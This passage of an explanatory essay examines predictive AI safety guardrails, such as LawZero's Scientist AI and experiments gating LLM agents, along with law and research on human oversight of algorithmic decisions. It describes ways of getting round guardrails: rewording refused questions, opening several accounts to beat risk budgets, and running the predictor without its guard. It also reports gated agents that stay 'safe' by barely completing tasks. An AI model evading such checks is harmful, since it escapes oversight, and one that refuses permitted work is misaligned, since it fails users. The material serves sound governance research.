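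The argument about C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that it rewards. Researchers could disprove a claim that R_shell is tiny by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training losses, but searching and finding none would not prove the claim.

The system is safe only if two further conditions hold. First, nobody chose the data or the starting assumptions in order to steer the result. Second, a perfectly honest predictor with the guardrail would itself stay within A_safe. An honest predictor is one whose answers depend only on the data and starting assumptions, so it can still be wrong.

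LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". It says the bound doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse by people, or agents built on the predictor, which excludes most of the dangers to Ana. The fraudster would be misusing an honest predictor, and a nurse who acts on a misleading forecast would be the victim of an honest mistake. The guardrail might still prevent some of this harm, but the theorem gives no estimate of how often. The guardrail also can't help if someone runs a copy of the predictor without the outer program.

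### Third parties, unknown hazards and many small answers

An answer can satisfy the person who asks and harm someone else. For example, when an insurer asks whether Ana will stop treatment, the answer helps the insurer but harms Ana. The rule can cover this because H can include harm to anyone, but the system also needs information about who is asking.

Suppose 95% of the people who ask about patients are nurses and 5% work for insurers. Ana, a patient, has a 1% chance of losing her insurance if the system doesn't answer. An answer leaves this at 1% if a nurse asked but raises it to 60% if an insurer did. If the system can't tell them apart, it estimates an average risk of about 4%. The excess is 1.4, so a threshold of 1 blocks the nurses as well. Verified access would let the system answer the nurses and refuse the insurers.

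The clinic could also forbid the software to send a patient's score to any account outside the clinic. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that guardrails which rely on a model's judgement can reduce violations but can't rule them out, whereas fixed rules can guarantee that some requirements are met. A fixed rule works well for keeping scores from the insurer, because the clinic knows in advance whom to exclude. A rule that recognised every question a fraudster might ask would be much harder to write.

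Withholding an answer can also harm a third party. If a nurse doesn't receive Ana's score, the nurse may not phone Ana, who may then stop treatment. The rule accounts for this harm only if H includes it. The paper assumes that withholding is the cautious choice and says that situations where it isn't need separate analysis. A hospital that relies on sepsis alerts clearly needs that analysis.

Some hazards may not be recognisable from the data. If the pneumonia records didn't mention intensive care, for example, a system trained on them could wrongly predict that a patient with asthma would be safe at home. It could also wrongly predict that giving this answer would do no harm, because both predictions would rest on the same misleading pattern. An ideal predictor would consider other explanations, drawing on what doctors have written about asthma, and would be less certain. But the theorem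 doesn't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise a given hazard.

Bengio and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold when the estimate of harm is uncertain. They mainly have in mind errors caused by too little computing power. If a hazard is missing from the data, the system may be wrong yet confident.

Answers that are acceptable individually can also add up to a serious risk. If each of 1,000 independent answers adds a 0.01% chance of harm, together they add about 9.5% (1 − 0.9999^1,000). If the chance of harm is 0.1% before any answers, the first answer raises it to 0.11%, an excess of about 0.1, so a threshold of 1 would not block it.

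The paper's guardrail applies α to each answer, while A_safe limits the total effect of the system's use. The paper notes that answers which each pass the guardrail could together violate A_safe, but it doesn't prove that the guardrail prevents this. Developers would have to show that for their own system, perhaps by keeping a running budget of risk. In the example, a total budget of 2 would run out after 63 answers.

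Such a budget would create new problems, which the paper leaves to future work. A fraudster could get around a separate budget for each user by opening several accounts, or he could exhaust a shared budget and leave the nurses without answers.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

In the paper's design, people define the harmful event in ordinary language, and the predictor allows for different readings of the definition. The designers also set α and A_safe. These choices are value judgements, and the people the predictions concern may have no say in them. A sheriff's office that wrote its own definition might count burglaries as harmful but not the eviction of families on its list. The guardrail would then release the list even if it predicted the evictions perfectly. LawZero accepts that its design "does not thereby produce a saint", because the predictor has no moral commitments of its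 own.

Defining harm well is also difficult for people with good intentions. The paper says that a definition with no loopholes, even for a system searching for them, would arguably solve the whole problem of making AI do what people intend. It argues that Scientist AI can use a less exact definition because training doesn't reward the predictor for getting around it. However, a fraudster can still search for loopholes by rewording his question until the system answers.

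A stricter limit may also weaken the theorem. Lowering A_safe makes more predictors count as dangerous, so R_shell may rise. The paper describes this trade-off but gives no way to resolve it.

### Experiments with predictive guardrails

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested guardrails of this general kind on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions. Some tasks were digital, such as filing a report without revealing private data. Others were simulated household chores. Each of four models worked under three conditions:

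- It acted without predictions.
- It could ask a predictor about the consequences of an action, and was free to ignore the reply.
- A gate checked its actions and blocked those that the predictor considered too risky, so the agent had to propose something else.

The agent and the predictor were normally the same model. The table shows the scores for the digital tasks, with safety first and task completion second, both out of 100.

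| Agent | No predictions | Optional advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

The gate made all four agents safer in the digital tasks, by 3 to 10 points, although two of them completed noticeably less of their work. In the household tasks, the share of chores completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents. With the gate, agents used 6.3 times as much text per digital task as they did without predictions, and 3.2 times as much per chore.

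Optional advice helped less. In the digital tasks, agents asked for it in 25% to 47% of cases and usually changed their next action afterwards. But they replaced an unsafe action with a safe one at a recorded rate of only 0% to 20%, depending on the model.

The predictions were often poor. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on recorded tasks, asking them to predict violations up to six actions ahead. Several models missed many more of the risky actions when they had to predict beyond the current one, even though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Most actions were safe, so a model could miss many risky ones and still be accurate overall.

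In another test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictor's explanations with irrelevant sentences. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that a guardrail can improve safety even if the agent doesn't use the predictions properly. That conclusion holds for the explanations, but the gate still received the predictor's original verdict on whether each action was risky.

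They then reversed the verdicts as well. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. An agent that can do almost nothing breaks few rules, so a guardrail's safety score means little without its completion score.

Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions with better information from trial runs, in which software carried out each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the result. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 with ordinary predictions to 82.4 with trial runs, and it completed slightly more work, but Qwen and GLM became no safer. A trial run shows what one action does, but an agent can still break a rule later.

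One household task shows how a gate can fail after a correct warning. An agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the first attempt, and the predictor recommended switching off the strip first. The strip had no working switch in the simulation, so the agent proposed pouring again. The predictor still identified the strip as live but lowered its risk estimate to 0.45. The gate blocked only risks of 0.7 or more, so it let the agent pour, and the task failed its safety check.

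Tests also need to cover what happens after a guardrail blocks something. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that once blocking changes an agent's later proposals, records from unguarded runs may not show the real trade-off between missed dangers and needless refusals. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison by running the agents with the gate on. A test of Scientist AI would have to let users reword questions it had refused.

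These experiments don't test the safety bound for Scientist AI, because the predictors were not trained as that design requires and the guardrails controlled agents, which the bound excludes. The results are more relevant to the plan to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' agents, a role in which LawZero calls it "the ideal solution". A better predictor might detect more of the later risks that these models missed. But the trial runs suggest that even accurate information about the next action may not make an agent safer.

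Nobody has yet built Scientist AI at scale, and the 2026 paper sets out requirements for marking the data but no finished method. As a cheaper first experiment, the paper suggests further training an existing language model on marked data with the new objective, then measuring whether the model reasons more accurately and behaves more safely.

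## Keeping human authority over predictions

A guardrail can withhold a prediction, but someone still has to decide what to do with the predictions it releases. The fourth gate gives that decision to a person with real power to refuse. People often call this a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers several jobs that need different information, time and power.

### Four kinds of human authority

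Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use three standard terms for human oversight. A human in the loop takes part in individual decisions, a human on the loop monitors an autonomous system and intervenes when something looks wrong, and a human in command has ultimate authority. The terms overlap in practice. The paper's example of a human in command is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects a model's safety predictions in a clinical trial, which a human in the loop would also do.

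It is clearer to separate four jobs by what the person decides:

| Job | Information needed | Time needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | Facts about the case that the model lacks, and how the model tends to err | Enough to examine every case | To decide differently without being punished for it |
| Supervising the system | Results across many cases, including cases the model missed | Regular checks, and a fast response when something goes wrong | To stop the system, with another way to do the work |
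| Deciding which uses are allowed | Who wants the predictions, for what purpose, and what could go wrong | Weeks before the first use, and again when the use changes | To refuse a use even if the institution's leaders want it |
| Hearing appeals | The reasons for the decision, the data behind it and the affected person's account | Enough to act before the harm is permanent | To reverse the decision and order a remedy |

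If a nurse at the clinic spent ten minutes on each of the 1,700 flags, she would need 283 hours, or about seven working weeks. At one minute each, she would finish in 28 hours but could do little more than read the score. Even with plenty of time and the right to reject any flag, she would have no say in whether the clinic sells the list to an insurer.

### What the law requires

Europe's main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the GDPR. It applies when three conditions hold:

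- Someone makes a decision about a person.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling.
- It has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way, as the refusal of a loan does.

Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the basis is contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Under European regulators' guidelines, a token review doesn't take a decision outside Article 22, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. The clinic's phone list is probably not covered, because a nurse chooses whom to phone and a call has no comparable effect on the patient.

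A lender refused a woman credit after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA could deny having made a decision.

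Suppose the clinic sells Ana's score to an insurer that almost always rejects people with high scores. Under the ruling, the clinic's score could itself count as the decision, even if an employee of the insurer signs every rejection. If the score is also health data, the clinic would need Ana's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. But the court gave no figure for how heavily the insurer must rely on the score, so an insurer that rejects only half of high-scoring applicants could argue that its staff make the decisions.

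The EU may loosen Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could use the contract exemption even if a person could have made the decision instead. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the rewrite moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

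A second compromise in April 2026 kept the prohibition but accepted part of the Commission's idea. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining that draft, states that the contract exemption can apply even if a human could make the decision. This clarification is in a recital, which guides how courts read the law. A lender that could afford human loan officers might therefore still automate its decisions, but its customers would keep their right to human intervention.

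The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists the main changes to the GDPR without mentioning Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position, so Article 22 had not changed by late October.

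Article 14 of the AI Act, whose duties start to apply in December 2027, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, whether or not a decision is solely automated. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the article doesn't require anyone to show that these people catch errors.

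Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. It exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Police who add past offences to a score could argue that it no longer rests solely on profiling, so a list like Pasco County's might escape the ban. A program that only adds up points might also not count as AI.

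In September 2026 California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. The effect of such a ban depends on how much a manager must do before a decision no longer counts as made by AI alone. California's privacy regulator set a standard in its separate rules on automated decisions, which the state approved in 2025. Reviewers must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who only clicks "approve" on a list of names would fail this test, but an outsider would need detailed records to prove it.

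### How well people correct predictions

These laws assume that people can recognise a bad prediction. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require such oversight. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable without fixing them.

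Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the people or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A hospital that gives its doctors a good model can therefore expect some improvement, but should not assume that the doctors will correct the model's mistakes. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so they mostly tested much weaker systems than today's.

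Experiments from 2025 found that people still follow bad advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% for diagnosis, while the others scored 85%. The others received correct advice, so the gap shows the effect of the errors but not whether the doctors would have done better with no advice.

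In a hiring experiment with 528 people, Kyra Wilson and colleagues simulated AI recommendations that favoured applicants of one race. Participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. With strongly biased recommendations, they chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters and had little information besides the CVs, so they had few ways to discover that the advice was wrong.

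Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, showing a judge a risk assessment did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score would have made them less accurate, so keeping a person in charge was the better choice here.

Human review has also corrected a faulty system in daily use. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide whether to investigate reports of child neglect or abuse. A technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In a 2022 study of the same county, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared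 the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation. The gap would have been 20 percentage points under the tool alone, but was 9 with the workers' decisions. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the workers chose the right children, but interviews suggested that they were compensating for limitations they knew the tool had.

The call workers heard the caller and could look up other records, so they had evidence that the score lacked. The clinic's nurse has a similar advantage if she knows her patients. But even useful corrections can do harm. Suppose she removes 450 of the 900 wrong flags and, by mistake, 200 of the 800 right ones. The share of flags that are right rises from 47% to 57%, and she makes 650 fewer calls. If a call halves the chance that a patient stops treatment, about 100 more patients will stop because of her review. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on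 what she does with the time she saves.

### How a rational doctor can do worse with a good model

People can misuse predictions even when they reason well. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational doctor who makes a worse decision with a sound model than she would without it.

The simulated doctor chooses between 10 and 20 units of chemotherapy. She gives the higher dose only if she expects it to add more than five months of life. The model predicts survival from body weight, without taking the dose as an input, so its prediction reflects whatever doses past patients received. The doctor doesn't see the training data. She first uses the prediction to update her beliefs about those patients and the treatment, then uses the updated beliefs to choose a dose.

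In the simulation, a patient who weighs 80 kilograms would live 4 months without treatment, and each unit of chemotherapy adds one month. Past patients of this weight received 12 units on average, so the model correctly predicts 16 months. The doctor knows the patient would live 4 months without treatment, so she attributes the other 12 to the drug. Her conclusion about the drug depends on how much of it she thinks the past patients received.

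| What the doctor sees and believes | Gain she expects from 10 extra units | Dose she gives | Actual survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction; correctly believes a unit adds 1 month | 10 months | 20 units | 24 months |
| Sees the prediction; correctly believes past patients got 12 units | 10 months | 20 units | 24 months |
| Sees the prediction; wrongly believes past patients got 30 units | 4 months | 10 units | 14 months |
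| No prediction; wrongly believes a unit adds 0.3 months | 3 months | 10 units | 14 months |
| Starts with the same wrong belief about the drug, then sees the prediction; correctly believes past patients got 12 units | About 10 months | 20 units | 24 months |

In the third row, the doctor was initially right about the drug. After seeing the prediction, she concluded that the drug was weak, because 30 units seemed to have added only 12 months. Her reasoning was sound, but it relied on one false belief about the training data. In the last row, a doctor who had underestimated the drug used the same prediction to correct that mistake.

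The table simplifies Nyberg and colleagues' simulation by treating the doctor as certain about past doses. In the simulation, she is uncertain about both the doses and the drug's effect, and she revises both beliefs when a prediction surprises her. The researchers varied one false belief at a time. False beliefs about past treatment could lead her to make worse decisions than she would without a model, but she often corrected false beliefs about the drug's effect. When the prediction model had the wrong form, a false belief about past patients' weights could also cause harm.

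How often this happens is unknown. The data were synthetic, the doctor saw only one prediction, and real doctors don't update their beliefs so precisely. In the simplified calculation, the doctor chooses the wrong dose only if she thinks past patients received more than 24 units, twice the true figure. But the simulation does undermine the common hope that a careful enough reviewer will make a sound model safe. She can't deduce what treatment past patients received, however carefully she reasons, so someone has to tell her.

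Nyberg and colleagues suggest asking future users what they believe about the training data, simulating their decisions with and without the model, and correcting any belief that leads to harm. For the clinic, the important question would be whether the patients in the old records had received calls, because calls would have lowered their risk.

### Does a signature add control?

If reviewers rarely catch errors, adding a reviewer may mainly change who gets the blame. The institution records that the reviewer made the decision. If the decision harms someone, the reviewer is responsible on paper, while the people who bought the system and allowed one minute per case are not. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning that patients can end up in the same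 position when doctors involve them in reviewing an AI system's output.

This argument applies strongly to a rushed reviewer who sees only a score, but much less to the call workers in Allegheny County, who had other evidence and used it. Three replies to the argument propose ways to help more reviewers do the same, or to rely less on reviewers.

A clinic could require nurses to give reasons for following a prediction as well as for overriding it. If only overriding requires an explanation, a tired nurse will find it easier to agree. Requiring a reason for both would remove that incentive, and a written reason such as "two missed pickups, and she told me about side effects" gives an appeal body something to check. But nurses can write the same sentence for every patient, so the clinic could ask for reasons only when a decision might seriously harm someone. It could also add a few deliberately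 wrong scores to the queue and measure how many the nurses catch, with a supervisor ready to correct any they miss.

Green would move the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify including it in the decision at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not proceed without approval. Under such a rule, Allegheny County could have cited its workers' record, but a clinic with no such record would have to test its oversight first. Public review is slower than assigning a nurse to sign forms, and many small agencies lack the staff to prepare the evidence.

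Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, go further and propose an institutional veto over whole uses of a technology. In military uses of AI research, they think, researchers write plenty of ethics statements but nobody has the authority to stop a harmful transfer. Their veto would cover transfer and deployment, not research, and would apply only after a predefined trigger, such as credible evidence of military use, surveillance of marginalised groups or a breach of international law. A committee would decide, with an appeals procedure and protection against retaliation.

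Universities could write such limits into their licences, with a right to audit the buyer, and funders could require grant recipients to have a review committee. A hospital, for example, could let a committee that includes patients review and block any sale of its prediction models' scores for insurance pricing, policing or immigration enforcement.

Sahoo and colleagues support the proposal with a simple model of responsibility. When six organisations share responsibility and each has a 95% chance of coordinating with the next, only about 13% of the responsibility is enforceable (0.95⁵ ÷ 6). The model assumes that the figure is 100% with a veto, so the calculation can't show that a veto works.

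Their historical examples are better evidence. American research ethics boards, created after the Tuskegee study left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, can stop a study before it begins. Sahoo and colleagues credit them with preventing abuses on that scale, but note that they protect only the participants and have no power over how others use the findings. Such a board could review the study behind the clinic's model but would have no say in whether an insurer could buy the model. Export controls come closer to governing use, since governments can require a licence that names the buyer and the intended use, audit the exporter and punish violations.

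A veto can also fail if the wrong people control it. Sahoo and colleagues want the affected communities to have binding power, not only an advisory role. Yet their sample committee requires only two community representatives alongside two academics and an expert in ethics or policy, so the others could outvote them. They acknowledge that an institution that refuses harmful contracts may lose money to one that accepts them, so they want funders to impose the same conditions on everyone.

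### When the person in charge wants the misuse

Human authority over predictions protects people least when the person who holds it wants to use a prediction to harm them. Requiring more human approval would not have restrained the sheriff's programme in Pasco County, because the people who approved the deputies' visits to families were in favour of the visits.

Internal supervision fails for the same reason if the sheriff controls the off switch. Requiring individual approval can still help if subordinates disagree with their leaders. A deputy with a protected right to refuse could decline to cite a family for long grass, and an analyst could decline to produce the list. A large programme needs many people to cooperate, so enough refusals could slow it down. But a sheriff who chooses and promotes his own staff can find people who will do the work.

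Appeals did eventually help in Pasco County, because a court outside the sheriff's control could hear the residents' case. But deputies had made thousands of visits by the time the sheriff's office settled. The residents also knew that deputies kept coming to their doors, while Ana may never learn that an insurer has her score. A government that used a simulation of immigrants to plan deportation raids could remove people before any court heard their cases.

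Deciding which uses are allowed protects people best, because it can stop a programme before the first visit, but only if someone other than the sheriff decides. A legislature could forbid police to use risk scores as a reason to visit people's homes. A county board could refuse to pay for the software, and the school district could refuse to share pupils' grades. Each of these bodies controls something the sheriff needs, which a veto committee appointed by him would not.

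A national government is harder to restrain, since it may also control the legislature and the regulator. Sahoo and colleagues describe the same weakness in nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but states with a veto can protect themselves and their allies. Courts, regional governments or hospitals that hold the data may still be able to refuse certain uses of it, but only those they know about. An outside body therefore also needs the right to inspect the system's records without asking the person it is supposed to restrain.
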